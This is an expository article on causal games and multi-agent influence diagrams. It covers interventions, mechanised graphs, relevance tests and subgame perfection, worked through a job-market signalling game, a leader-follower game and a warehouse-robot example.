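# Commitment and timing of actions in causal games

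## Causal games, policies and interventions

A causal game is a mathematical model of several agents whose decisions affect one another. It uses a graph in which the nodes stand for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and the arrows run from causes to effects. Because the arrows are causal, an analyst can use the model to work out what would happen if someone outside the game intervened, for example by taxing an outcome or taking a decision out of an agent's hands. The same method applies to a change from inside the game, when one agent commits to a course of action before the others choose theirs.

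Questions about the effect of a change in a game are harder than ordinary questions of cause and effect because agents revise their plans when they learn something. A sprinkler wets the pavement whether or not anyone announced it, but a firm that hears of a new tax may set its prices differently from a firm that does not. The effect of a change therefore depends on which agents learn of it in time to revise their plans, and on what each agent can see when it acts.

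*Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) motivates the subject with a supply chain. Suppose a parts maker loses one of its two production lines. If it tells its customers before they settle their purchasing plans for the season, they order some parts elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price, and their factories keep running. If it doesn't tell them, they plan for a supplier with two lines, and some of their deliveries don't arrive. The breakdown is the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ because the customers' plans do. Whether the supplier gains by telling them has to be computed, since some of those customers may not come back.

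### Networks and interventions

The simplest model in the family, the Bayesian network, has no agents in it. It consists of a directed acyclic graph (nodes joined by arrows, with no way of following the arrows round in a loop) and one table of probabilities for each node. Each node is a random variable. The nodes with arrows into a variable V are its parents, and V's table gives the probability of each value of V for every combination of values of the parents. Multiplying the entries together yields the probability of any complete state of affairs:

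$$\Pr(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

Fox borrows an example from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causal graphs underlies causal games. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler can each make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. With four seasons and four yes-or-no variables, a full list of joint probabilities has 63 free numbers. The network's five tables need only 17, because the graph leaves out arrows between variables that don't directly depend on each other. For example, slipperiness depends on the season only through wetness, so no arrow runs from the season to slipperiness.

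A Bayesian network can be used to predict one variable from observations of another, but not to predict the effects of an action, because its arrows need only reflect statistical dependence. In a *causal Bayesian network*, each variable's probability table also describes a mechanism that stays the same when someone intervenes on a different variable. This assumption makes the effect of an intervention easy to calculate. A *hard intervention*, written do(Y = y), forces the variable Y to take the value y. To calculate its effect, one deletes the arrows into Y, sets Y to y with probability 1, and leaves every other table unchanged.

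This is why seeing a variable take a value and setting it to that value can support different conclusions. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running may conclude that the season is probably dry and rain is unlikely. Someone who has just switched the sprinkler on by hand learns nothing about the season from seeing it run, because the intervention removed the arrow from season to sprinkler.

A *soft intervention* is more general. It replaces the table of Y with a new one, which may still be random and may have different parents. In Fox's example, somebody puts up a gazebo in certain seasons, so that the wetness of the pavement now depends directly on the season as well as on rain and sprinkler. If an intervention $\mathcal{I}$ gives new tables to a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$, the new joint distribution is

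$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{I}}(\mathbf{v})=\prod_{Y\in\mathbf{Y}}\mathcal{I}(y\mid \mathrm{pa}^{*}_{Y})\cdot\prod_{V\notin\mathbf{Y}}\Pr(v\mid \mathrm{pa}_V)$$

where the asterisk marks the new parents. A hard intervention is the special case in which the new table puts all its probability on one value.

### Decisions and payoffs in the graph

Ronald Howard, James Matheson and others developed influence diagrams in the 1970s to model the decisions of a single agent. These diagrams add two kinds of node to a Bayesian network: decision nodes, which have no probability table until the agent supplies one, and utility nodes, which hold the agent's payoffs. Koller and Milch (2003) extended the idea to several agents in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, arguing that traditional representations of games obscure much of the structure of real situations. The conference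 version (Koller and Milch, 2001) showed how to break a large game into smaller interacting games and solve these in sequence, which can greatly reduce computation.

A *multi-agent influence diagram*, or MAID, consists of a set of agents and a directed acyclic graph of chance, decision and utility variables. Each decision and utility variable belongs to one agent. The modeller supplies tables for the chance and utility variables. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes the variable before acting, so a missing arrow means that the agent acts without knowing that variable's value.

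What the agents supply are decision rules. A *decision rule* $\pi_D$ gives the probability of each action at the decision D, for every combination of things that the agent may observe there. An agent's *policy* is the collection of all its decision rules, and a *policy profile* π is the collection of everyone's policies. A rule is *pure* if it never randomises. Once there is a rule for every decision, nothing in the diagram lacks a table, and it turns into an ordinary Bayesian network with the joint distribution

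$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{d},\mathbf{u})=\prod_{V\notin\mathbf{D}}\Pr(v\mid \mathrm{pa}_V)\cdot\prod_{D\in\mathbf{D}}\pi_D(d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$$

Here x, d and u are the values of the chance, decision and utility variables, and **D** is the set of decisions. The environment determines the first product, and the agents determine the second.

None of this requires the arrows to be causal. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) still used MAIDs in the older, non-causal sense. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced the causal reading, defining a *causal game* as a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever decision rules the agents choose. This condition matters because an analyst who wants to ask about interventions cannot know beforehand which rules the agents will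 use. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues had earlier defined a narrower kind of causal game, essentially a game of private beliefs whose outcomes come from an unknown causal model. The field is young and mostly theoretical. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025), which restates the definitions for practitioners, describes practical applications as limited so far.

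Their example of deterrence illustrates an intervention in a game. A state has strong or weak military capabilities, with equal probability. It sends an adversary an explicit or vague warning, and the adversary attacks or holds back. The state gets 1 if the adversary holds back, 0 if the adversary attacks while the state is strong, and −1 if the adversary attacks while it is weak. Suppose the state warns explicitly exactly when it is strong, and the adversary attacks exactly when the state is weak, whatever the warning. Anyone who observes an explicit warning can then infer that the state is strong and expect it to get 1. Now suppose the state's allies force it always to warn explicitly. The warning no longer gives any information about the state's capabilities. The state is still weak half the time, and the adversary attacks in those cases, so the expected payoff under do(explicit warning)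 is ½ · 1 + ½ · (−1) = 0.

That calculation holds both policies fixed. The graph needs more nodes to show whether the two sides would keep to these policies if they had known of the allies' demand beforehand. These nodes, called mechanism variables, represent the decision rules and probability tables themselves.

### Best responses and equilibria

A policy profile fixes the probabilities of all the payoffs, so each agent i has an expected utility under it, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U^i]$, the expected sum of that agent's utility variables. A policy is a *best response* if the agent could not get more by switching to another policy while the others keep theirs. A *Nash equilibrium* is a policy profile in which every agent plays a best response:

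$$\mathbb{E}_{(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})}[U^i]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde{\pi}^i,\pi^{-i})}[U^i]\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \tilde{\pi}^i$$

with $\pi^{-i}$ standing for the policies of everyone except i. The alternatives include changes of the agent's whole policy, at all its decisions at once.

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one to another. Hammond and colleagues therefore treat a question about a causal game as having a set of answers, one for each equilibrium, unless the person asking narrows it down ("is it true in every equilibrium that…?") or gives some reason to expect one equilibrium over the rest. The nearest rival formalism, settable systems, instead includes in the model the procedure that selects an equilibrium. That yields a single answer but requires a claim about the agents that the modeller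 may have no evidence for.

An implicit assumption is that all agents know the tables of the game, and so agree about which game they are playing. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that ordinary MAIDs cannot in general represent agents who disagree on this, or who hold different beliefs about each other's beliefs. Their paper addresses this gap.

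### The job-market game

The standard example in this literature is a version of the economist Michael Spence's 1973 job-market signalling game. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability ½ each. The worker knows their own temperament and decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job, using an automated system that observes the worker's education but not their temperament.

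A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gets 3 if it hires a hard worker, −2 if it hires a lazy one, −1 if it rejects a hard worker (it has missed an opportunity) and 0 if it rejects a lazy one. In the table, the worker's payoff comes first.

| Temperament | University | Job offer | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | yes | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
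| Hard-working | no | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy | yes | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy | no | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The graph has five nodes: the temperament X, the worker's decision D¹, the firm's decision D², and the utilities U¹ and U². An arrow runs from X to D¹, because the worker knows X, and another from D¹ to D², because the firm sees the worker's education. There is no arrow from X to D². The worker's utility has arrows from X, D¹ and D², while the firm's has arrows only from X and D². A game tree of the same situation, as Fox notes, needs four nodes for the firm's one decision. A reader of the tree has to compare payoffs at the ends of the branches to discover that the firm does not care about education for its own sake, whereas the graph shows this by the missing arrow from D¹ to U².

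The firm cares about education only as evidence of whether a candidate is hard-working. If it believes the candidate is hard-working with probability μ, its expected payoff is 3μ − 2(1 − μ) = 5μ − 2 from making an offer and −μ from rejecting. It therefore prefers to make an offer when μ > ⅓, prefers to reject when μ < ⅓, and is indifferent when μ = ⅓. With no evidence, μ is ½, so the firm makes an offer.

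Hammond and colleagues list three families of Nash equilibria:

- *No university.* The worker never goes. The firm hires everyone without a degree, and would hire a graduate with some probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The worker's expected payoff is 5.
- *Part university.* A lazy worker never goes and a hard-working one goes with probability ½. The firm hires every graduate, and hires those without a degree with probability ⅘. The worker's expected payoff is 4.
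- *All university.* The worker always goes. The firm hires every graduate, and would hire someone without a degree with some probability q of at most ⅗. The worker's expected payoff is 7/2.

The part-university equilibrium is the least obvious of these and worth checking by hand. Begin with the firm. Only hard workers hold degrees, so for a graduate μ = 1 and the firm makes an offer. Candidates without a degree are hard-working with probability ¼ / (¼ + ½) = ⅓. That is the point of indifference, and hiring them ⅘ of the time is as good for the firm as anything else it could do. Now the worker. A hard-working one gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going to university and ⅘ · 5 = 4 by staying away, and so has no objection to tossing a coin. A lazy one would get 5 − 2 = 3 by going and gets 4 by staying away. Nobody can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Multiplying the tables as in the formula for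 the joint distribution gives the five cases that can occur:

| Temperament | University | Job | Probability | Worker | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | yes | yes | ½ · ½ · 1 = ¼ | 4 | 3 |
| Hard-working | no | yes | ½ · ½ · ⅘ = ⅕ | 5 | 3 |
| Hard-working | no | no | ½ · ½ · ⅕ = 1/20 | 0 | −1 |
| Lazy | no | yes | ½ · 1 · ⅘ = ⅖ | 5 | −2 |
| Lazy | no | no | ½ · 1 · ⅕ = 1/10 | 0 | 0 |

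The worker's expected payoff is ¼ · 4 + ⅕ · 5 + ⅖ · 5 = 4, as claimed. The firm's is ½, as in the other two families, where the firm hires everybody. Which equilibrium they play can change the worker's payoff by up to 1.5 but doesn't affect the firm's.

The other two families are quicker to check. If nobody goes to university, the lack of a degree is no evidence of anything, the firm hires, and the worker already has the best payoff in the table. If everybody goes, a lazy worker gets 3 and would get 5q by staying away, which is where the limit of ⅗ on q comes from. The firm pays nothing for its treatment of candidates without a degree, since in that equilibrium it never meets one. (Whether an agent would really do what its policy prescribes for a situation that never arises is a question for the choice of equilibrium concept.)

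There are no other equilibria. University reduces a lazy worker's payoff more than a hard-working one's, so whenever a lazy worker is willing to go, a hard worker strictly prefers to. Suppose all hard workers go and some lazy ones don't. The firm then rejects candidates without a degree, who are all lazy, and hires graduates, at least half of whom are hard-working. A lazy worker who doesn't go gets 0 but would get 3 by going, so this is not an equilibrium. In the remaining case, no lazy workers go and hard workers go with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If that probability is below ½, the firm prefers to hire everyone without a degree, so no hard worker would go. If it is above ½, the firm prefers to reject them all, so every hard worker would go.

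Since there are several equilibria, even a simple predictive question has several answers. The worker's expected payoff, given that the worker went to university, is 4 in the part-university equilibrium, where only hard workers go, and 7/2 in the all-university equilibria. The no-university equilibria are excluded because the observation has probability zero in them.

### The leader-follower game

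*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) takes the second, smaller game from work by Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer on computing the best strategies to commit to. The leader chooses T or B (top or bottom row) and the follower chooses L or R (left or right column). The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

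The graph has two decisions and two utilities, with an arrow from each decision to each utility. It has no chance variables and no arrow between the decisions, so neither agent observes the other's choice. As long as this holds, the labels "leader" and "follower" have no effect on the game.

Played this way, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, (T, L), which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1. The leader gets more from T than from B whether the follower plays L (2 rather than 1) or R (4 rather than 3). T is therefore also better against any mixture of L and R, so the leader's only best response is T. If the leader plays T, the follower gets 1 from L and 0 from R, and so plays L.

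Both players would do better at (B, R), where the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 2. But (B, R) is not an equilibrium, because a leader who expects R can get 4 by playing T. A follower who expects T has no reason to play R.

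## Finding which decision rules respond to which

The graph of the job-market game shows that the firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament. It doesn't show that the firm would think less of a degree if it expected lazy workers to go to university too. An ordinary game graph can't show this dependence between two decision rules because it has nodes for decisions but none for the rules behind them. Hammond and colleagues add nodes for the rules in what they call a *mechanised graph*.

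### Adding the mechanisms

The construction first gives every variable V an extra parent, its *mechanism variable* M_V, which represents V's distribution given its other parents. For a chance or utility variable, this is the probability table, written Θ_V. For a decision D, it is the decision rule, written Π_D. The original variables are called *object-level variables*. At this stage no mechanism influences any other, and the graph is called the *independent mechanised graph*. This graph is enough for a network without agents, but in a game some mechanisms respond to others, because agents choose their decision rules in light of the other mechanisms.

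The modeller therefore has to state how agents choose. A *rationality relation* r_D assigns to each setting of the other mechanisms the set of decision rules that the agent may adopt at D. This set is never empty, and it has several members when the agent is indifferent between rules. The usual relation is best response, applied to each decision separately with the rules at all other decisions held fixed. A policy profile that satisfies every relation at once is a *rational outcome*. If each agent has only one decision, as in both running games, the rational outcomes under best response are exactly the Nash equilibria. An agent with several decisions might satisfy the relation at each of them and still gain by changing two rules together. Other relations can describe agents who settle for any payoff within ε of the best, or who act at random.

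The remaining step is to draw arrows from mechanisms into decision rules. The job-market game has five mechanisms, so each of its two rules could have arrows from the other four. An arrow from M_V to Π_D stays only if M_V is *relevant* to Π_D, meaning that a change in M_V alone can change the set of rules that r_D allows.

No arrows run into the tables Θ_V, which are the facts of the game. As before, the model assumes that all agents know them.

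### Open and closed paths

Nobody could check relevance by trying out every possible table. Fortunately one can read it off the graph, using a criterion of Pearl's called *d-separation*. Take two variables A and B, and suppose that the values of some other variables are known. Follow each path from A to B, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Whether the path is open depends on each variable W along the way:

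- If W sits in a chain (→ W →) or a fork (← W →), the path is open at W unless W is known.
- If W is a collider (→ W ←), the path is closed at W unless W or one of its descendants is known.

If every path between A and B is closed, A and B are independent given what is known, in every distribution that fits the graph. If any path is open, they are dependent in at least one such distribution.

Surprisingly, knowing the value of a collider, which is a common effect, makes its causes dependent even if they were otherwise independent. Within a given season, for example, rain and the sprinkler are independent, but someone who finds the pavement wet and the sprinkler off will conclude that it has probably rained. For the same reason, a firm that sees a degree needs to know who goes to university.

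### Two tests for relevance

Suppose agent i is choosing a rule for D while everything else stays fixed. Only the agent's utility variables downstream of D are at stake. Writing $U^i_D$ for their sum, the agent wants to maximise

$$\sum_{\mathrm{pa}_D}\Pr(\mathrm{pa}_D)\sum_d \pi_D(d\mid\mathrm{pa}_D)\,\mathbb{E}[U^i_D\mid d,\mathrm{pa}_D]$$

Another mechanism can enter this sum by changing what an action is worth in a given situation (the expectation on the right) or by changing how often the situation arises (the probability on the left). *Strategic reachability*, the test that Koller and Milch devised for decision rules and Hammond and colleagues extended to all mechanisms, covers only the worth of actions. M_V passes it if, in the independent mechanised graph,

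$$M_V\not\perp U^i\cap\mathrm{Desc}_D\mid D,\mathrm{Pa}_D$$

In words, there is an open path from M_V to one of the agent's utilities downstream of D, given the agent's action and everything it observes at D. The *best-response test* of Hammond and colleagues also admits M_V if

$$M_V\not\perp \mathrm{Pa}_D$$

that is, if there is an open path, with nothing known, from M_V to something the agent observes at D.

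Because the agent can plan a separate action for each situation, the best action in a situation is the same whether that situation is common or rare, as long as its probability is positive. But a situation of probability zero contributes nothing to expected utility, so the agent may plan any action for it and still be playing a best response. A mechanism that determines whether a situation can arise therefore changes the set of best responses. The strategic test ignores this effect, so it suits agents who plan sensibly even for situations they never expect to meet, an assumption that corresponds to subgame perfect equilibrium.

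Under either test, a mechanism that fails is irrelevant in every game with that graph, but if it passes, Koller and Milch's completeness result guarantees only that it is relevant in *some* game with that graph. Published diagrams also follow different conventions. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) uses strategic reachability where Mishra and colleagues use the best-response test, and in Koller and Milch's 2001 paper the arrows run the other way, from a decision to the decisions it relies on.

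The arrows are also claims about cause and effect, so they can help us study systems whose game graph nobody has written down. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives an algorithm that uses the output of a causal discovery procedure to identify the game graph, including which variables are decisions and which are utilities. The paper also converts game graphs back into mechanised graphs and proves a lemma connecting the resulting arrows to strategic relevance.

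### The tests on the job-market game

The worker observes their temperament X before choosing D¹, and the firm observes D¹ before choosing D². Applying both tests to the eight possible arrows gives the following results.

| Arrow | Path that matters | Strategic test | Best-response test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's rule → worker's rule | Π² → D² → U¹ | yes | yes |
| Worker's payoffs → worker's rule | Θ_U¹ → U¹ | yes | yes |
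| Temperament odds → worker's rule | Θ_X → X | no | yes |
| Firm's payoffs → worker's rule | none | no | no |
| Worker's rule → firm's rule | Π¹ → D¹ ← X → U² | yes | yes |
| Firm's payoffs → firm's rule | Θ_U² → U² | yes | yes |
| Temperament odds → firm's rule | Θ_X → X → U² | yes | yes |
| Worker's payoffs → firm's rule | none | no | no |

The worker's best choice depends on the firm's hiring rule. If the firm hires everybody, a hard worker gets 5 by staying away from university and 4 by going. If it hires only graduates, the same worker gets 0 by staying away and 4 by going.

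The firm's reliance on the worker's decision rule is less obvious, because the firm sees what the worker did. In the path Π¹ → D¹ ← X → U², education is a collider, and the firm's observation of it opens the path. A degree means μ = 1 if only hard workers go to university, so the firm should hire its holder, but it means μ = 0 if only lazy workers go, so the firm should reject them. Koller and Milch make this point with a card game in which one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player has to know the first player's betting rule to work out what the bet reveals about the card.

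The two tests disagree only about whether the worker's rule responds to the temperament odds. Lazy workers know they are lazy, so the number of other lazy workers doesn't affect whether university is worth the trouble. But if every worker were hard-working, the part of the rule for lazy workers would never apply, and any choice there would be equally good. This makes no difference when the odds are ½ each, because both parts of the rule apply.

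No arrow runs from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because a worker who knows whom the firm will hire doesn't also need to know why. A hiring subsidy could still affect the worker's choice, but only by changing the firm's rule.

### The tests on the leader-follower game

In the leader-follower game, neither player observes anything before acting, so the two tests give the same result. The path Π² → D² → U¹ makes the follower's rule relevant to the leader's, and the path Π¹ → D¹ → U² makes the leader's rule relevant to the follower's. Each player's payoffs are also relevant to their own rule.

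But the leader prefers T whatever the follower does, so with these payoffs the arrow from the follower's rule to the leader's makes no difference. If the leader's payoff at (B, R) were 5 instead of 3, the leader would respond to R with B, and the arrow would matter. The graph is the same in both cases, so determining whether the arrow matters also requires checking the payoffs.

Now suppose the follower sees the leader's action before moving, so that the graph has an arrow from D¹ to D². The follower's best reply is L to T and R to B, however likely each may be. Accordingly the strategic test drops the arrow from the leader's rule to the follower's, since knowledge of D¹ closes the path Π¹ → D¹ → U². The best-response test keeps it. A follower who is certain of seeing T can plan to answer B with L at no cost, and that plan stops being a best response as soon as the leader might play B. (Plans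 of this kind are how empty threats get into Nash equilibria.)

Koller and Milch say that the second mover doesn't rely on the first in such a game. But their 2001 definition of relevance, read literally, implies that it does, for just this reason. The version that Hammond and colleagues quote fixes this with a clause about situations with probability zero.

### Cycles between rules

An object-level graph never contains a loop, but the arrows between mechanisms may form one. If they don't, an analyst can find the decision rules one at a time, beginning with a rule that doesn't depend on any other. Koller and Milch give an example with no loop, even though one player never observes what the other did. Alice wants a patio with a view of the sea and considers poisoning the tree in her neighbour Bob's garden that blocks it. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned the tree, but he can see how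 sick it is and call a tree doctor. The cause of the sickness doesn't affect his decision once he knows how sick the tree is, so the analyst can find his rule first, then Alice's rule for building the patio, and finally her rule for poisoning the tree.

In both running games, each rule depends on the other, so neither can be worked out first. The analyst has to look for a pair of rules that respond to each other. There may be many such pairs, as in the job-market game with its three families of equilibria, or only one, as in the leader-follower game.

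A game may also have no set of decision rules that satisfies all the rationality relations. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, one winning if the coins match and the other if they differ, and the rationality relations allow only pure best responses. Each player has a best response to anything the other might do, but in no pair of pure rules is each a best response to the other. If the players may randomise, an equilibrium exists. More generally, Koller and Milch's results guarantee at least one Nash equilibrium in games with sufficient recall, meaning that no agent's *own* rules form a cycle under the strategic test. An agent who forgets earlier actions or observations can violate this condition, and Fox shows that a game with such agents may have no equilibrium in policies that randomise separately at each decision.

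Cycles also determine how much of a game an analyst must solve at once. Koller and Milch consider a road with building plots on both sides, whose owners build in turn from north to south. Each owner cares about the neighbouring plots and sees what stands immediately to the north. Each cycle links only the rules of two owners on opposite sides of the road, so Koller and Milch's algorithm solves one pair at a time. On the computers of 2001, it took about an hour and 21 minutes to solve a road whose game tree would have 3⁶⁸ end points.

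### Redrawing the graph after an intervention

The object-level graph determines the arrows between mechanisms, so an intervention that changes this graph can also add or remove those arrows. Mishra and colleagues call such a change in the arrows a *side effect* of the intervention. They prove that if an intervention gives a variable Z new parents, the arrow from M_V to Π_D disappears whenever every open path that produces it contains an arrow into Z that the intervention cuts.

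Suppose a regulator wants the firm's hiring rule not to depend on the worker's rule for going to university. The regulator could dictate the hiring rule, for example by making the firm reject everyone, but that takes the choice away from the firm. The regulator could instead break the paths. Under the best-response test there are two, Π¹ → D¹ ← X → U² and the single arrow Π¹ → D¹. The intervention do(D¹ = university) cuts every arrow into D¹, breaking both. Every candidate then has a degree, whatever rule the worker would have followed, so a firm that knows about the intervention can ignore that rule.

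Deleting the arrow from D¹ to D², so that the firm can't see the worker's education, also removes the dependence. With no evidence about any candidate, the firm hires everyone, and a worker who knows this has no reason to go to university. Of the three families of outcomes, only the one without university remains. In it, the worker gets 5 and the firm gets ½ as before.

Mishra and colleagues give this as an example of a side effect, but it doesn't meet the condition in their proposition, because neither path contains an arrow into D². The dependence vanishes because the firm no longer observes D¹, which closes the collider. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, so finding all the side effects of an intervention requires running the test again on the new graph.

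Mishra and colleagues also define a *minimum intervention set*, the smallest set of object-level variables one must intervene on to break a given dependence. To find it, one lists the variables on each open path that have an arrow into them on that path, then takes the smallest set that includes at least one variable from every list. In the job-market game the lists are {D¹, U²} and {D¹}, so the minimum set is {D¹}. The size of the set measures how robust the dependence is to outside interference. Under the strategic test only the longer path counts, so {U²} would work equally well. A scheme that made lazy and hard-working employees equally valuable to the firm would give it no reason to care what a degree reveals. Since the definition includes only variables on the paths, it omits D², where hiding the worker's education takes effect.

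Someone redesigning a game may instead want to change what agents know while preserving the dependences between mechanisms. An intervention is *incentive invariant* if the same pairs of mechanisms have an open path under the best-response test before and after it. This guarantee is weaker than the name suggests. If the firm can see the worker's temperament as well as their education, all six arrows from the best-response test remain and no new one appears, so the change is incentive invariant. But the firm can now hire the hard-working and reject the lazy without needing a degree as evidence. The arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's remains only because the worker's rule determines which combinations of temperament and education have probability zero. The strategic test disregards such cases, so it removes the arrow.

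## Choosing an equilibrium concept that rules out empty threats

A Nash equilibrium does not restrict what a policy prescribes in situations that never arise when all agents follow their policies. An agent can therefore plan an action it would regret taking, without reducing its own payoff. Such a plan is an empty threat if other agents chose their policies to avoid triggering it. In the leader-follower game, an empty threat can decide the outcome when the follower can see what the leader does.

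### The leader-follower game with an observed move

If we add an arrow from the leader's decision to the follower's and keep the payoffs the same, the follower's decision rule now has two parts, a reply to T and a reply to B, which makes four pure rules.

| Follower's rule | If leader plays T | If leader plays B | Leader's best action | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | T | yes |
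| L after T, R after B | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | B | yes |
| R after T, L after B | 4, 0 | 1, 0 | T | no |
| Always R | 4, 0 | 3, 2 | T | no |

The last two rules fail because the follower gets 0 by answering T with R but would get 1 by answering with L. The first rule survives. A leader who expects L after either move plays T, which gives it 2 instead of the 1 it would get from B. The follower then gets 1, the most it can get against T.

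But if the leader did play B, the follower would get 0 from L and 2 from R. A leader who expects the follower to act sensibly would therefore play B and get 3. The threat can keep the leader at T even if it is uncertain. If the follower plans to play L after B with probability ½, B is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 = 2 to the leader, no more than T.

The threat also hurts the follower, who gets 1 under it and 2 without it. Other empty threats would benefit the agent that makes them if they were believed. Hammond and colleagues (2021) describe two driverless taxis that stop one after the other at either an expensive or a cheap hotel. If the second taxi's policy is to stop at the expensive hotel whatever the first does, the first should stop at the cheap one. Yet if the first taxi stopped at the expensive hotel anyway, the second would get 2 by joining it and 3 by going to the cheap hotel. The game has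 three pure Nash equilibria, and only one of them contains no empty threat.

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a policy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved separately. In such an equilibrium, the follower must choose L after T and R after B. Given those replies, the leader plays B, so only (B, R) remains, with payoffs of 3 and 2. The follower could make its threat believable by committing to L beforehand, but that would be a different game, with an extra move at the start.

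### Subgames in a causal game

In a game tree, a subgame is a branch that one can cut off without separating positions that the player to move can't tell apart. A causal game has no branches, so Hammond and colleagues define its subgames by asking which mechanisms an agent needs to know. A set of variables **V**′ forms a *subdiagram* if it meets two conditions:

- If **V**′ contains a decision D, it also contains every variable whose mechanism is relevant to D's rule under the strategic test.
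- If **V**′ contains two variables, it also contains everything on any directed path from one to the other.

The first condition ensures that nothing outside the set can change which rules are best inside it. The second keeps the probability tables inside the set consistent with the original game. The analyst turns a subdiagram into a *subgame* by fixing the values of the variables outside it, so one subdiagram can yield several subgames. A subgame is *feasible* if some policy profile gives those outside values a positive probability. Subgame perfection requires a Nash equilibrium in every feasible subgame.

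In the observed leader-follower game, the smallest subdiagram consists of the follower's decision and the follower's utility. The leader's decision lies outside it and can be either T or B, so there is one subgame after each. Under the best-response test, which keeps the arrow from the leader's rule to the follower's, the follower's decision couldn't be separated from the leader's. So which parts of a game can be solved separately depends on how rational the agents are.

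The arrows between decision rules also give the order in which to solve the game. One first collects the rules into groups, putting two rules in the same group if each depends on the other, directly or through further rules. If each group is then drawn as a single node, the resulting *condensed relevance graph* has no cycles, however many cycles there were inside the groups. The analyst works through it as follows:

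1. Start with a group whose rules depend on no rule outside it.
2. Find an equilibrium for that group in each of its subgames.
3. Put these rules into the game as if they were the tables of chance variables.
4. Go on to a group that depends only on rules already found, and repeat until none are left.

This method applies backward induction, the usual way of solving a game tree from its end points, to groups of rules. In the observed leader-follower game, it finds the follower's rule first and then the leader's. The program that Hammond and colleagues published in 2021 does the same for larger games. If a group contains one decision, the program picks the action with the highest expected utility in each situation. If it contains several, the program converts the group into a small game tree and passes it to Gambit, a standard solver. Such a tree grows exponentially with the number of decisions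 and observations in it, and according to Fox, solving a game in parts reduces the work exponentially in the best case.

A group may have more than one equilibrium. Choosing a different one at step 2 can change what the agents in later groups want to do, so a game may have several subgame perfect equilibria.

### More subgames than in the game tree

Every subgame of a game tree has a counterpart in the matching causal game, but the causal game may have additional subgames. Hammond and colleagues show this by changing the firm's preferences in the job-market game. The firm now needs someone with a degree and doesn't mind whether they are lazy, so in the graph, an arrow from education to the firm's utility replaces the arrow from temperament.

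The tree keeps its shape and still has no proper subgame (one smaller than the whole game). The firm can't tell a hard-working graduate from a lazy one, so any subgame containing one of these positions must contain the other, and only the whole tree contains both. In the graph, temperament no longer matters to the firm, and once the firm sees the worker's education, it doesn't need to know the worker's rule. The graph has three proper subdiagrams, each with two subgames.

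For example, suppose the firm gets 3 from hiring a graduate, −2 from hiring anyone else and 0 from rejecting a candidate, and the worker's payoffs are unchanged. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm plans to reject everybody and the worker never goes to university, so both get 0. Planning to reject graduates doesn't reduce the firm's payoff, because no graduates apply. The tree has no proper subgames, so this equilibrium is subgame perfect there. In the causal game, the firm's decision after seeing a degree is a subgame, so subgame perfection requires the firm to hire. Every worker then goes to university, the worker's expected payoff is 7/2 and the firm's is 3.

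Every subgame perfect equilibrium of the causal game is also subgame perfect in the tree, but the tree can have additional ones, as it does here. An analyst who prefers trees can still rule out the firm's threat, but needs a stricter equilibrium concept.

### The warehouse robots

Hammond and colleagues' main example for comparing equilibrium concepts has two robots in a warehouse. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it breaks something with probability ⅓. Robot two keeps the warehouse tidy. It sees how fast robot one moves, but not whether anything has broken, and decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs any breakage but obstructs robot one with probability ½, in which case robot one fails to complete its order.

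Robot one gets 5 for completing an order quickly, 2 for completing it slowly and −3 for a breakage. Robot two gets 6 if everything ends up in a state of repair and pays 1 for patrolling. The expected payoffs, with robot one's first, are:

| | Patrol | No patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Slow | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Three of the four cells follow directly from the description. For example, without a patrol a quick robot one gets 5 − ⅓ · 3 = 4, and robot two gets ⅔ · 6 = 4. Robot one's payoff for moving quickly during a patrol is less clear, and its exact value matters. If obstruction and breakage are independent, it should be ½ · 5 − ⅓ · 3 = 1.5. Hammond and colleagues use 2, which is correct if an obstructed robot doesn't break anything either, since ½ · (5 − ⅓ · 3) = 2.

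In one Nash equilibrium, robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols whatever robot one does. Robot one would get only 1 by slowing down, and robot two would get only 4 by staying put. But robot two's plan to patrol after a slow move is an empty threat. A slow robot breaks nothing, so robot two would get 6 by staying put and saving its energy, rather than 5 by patrolling.

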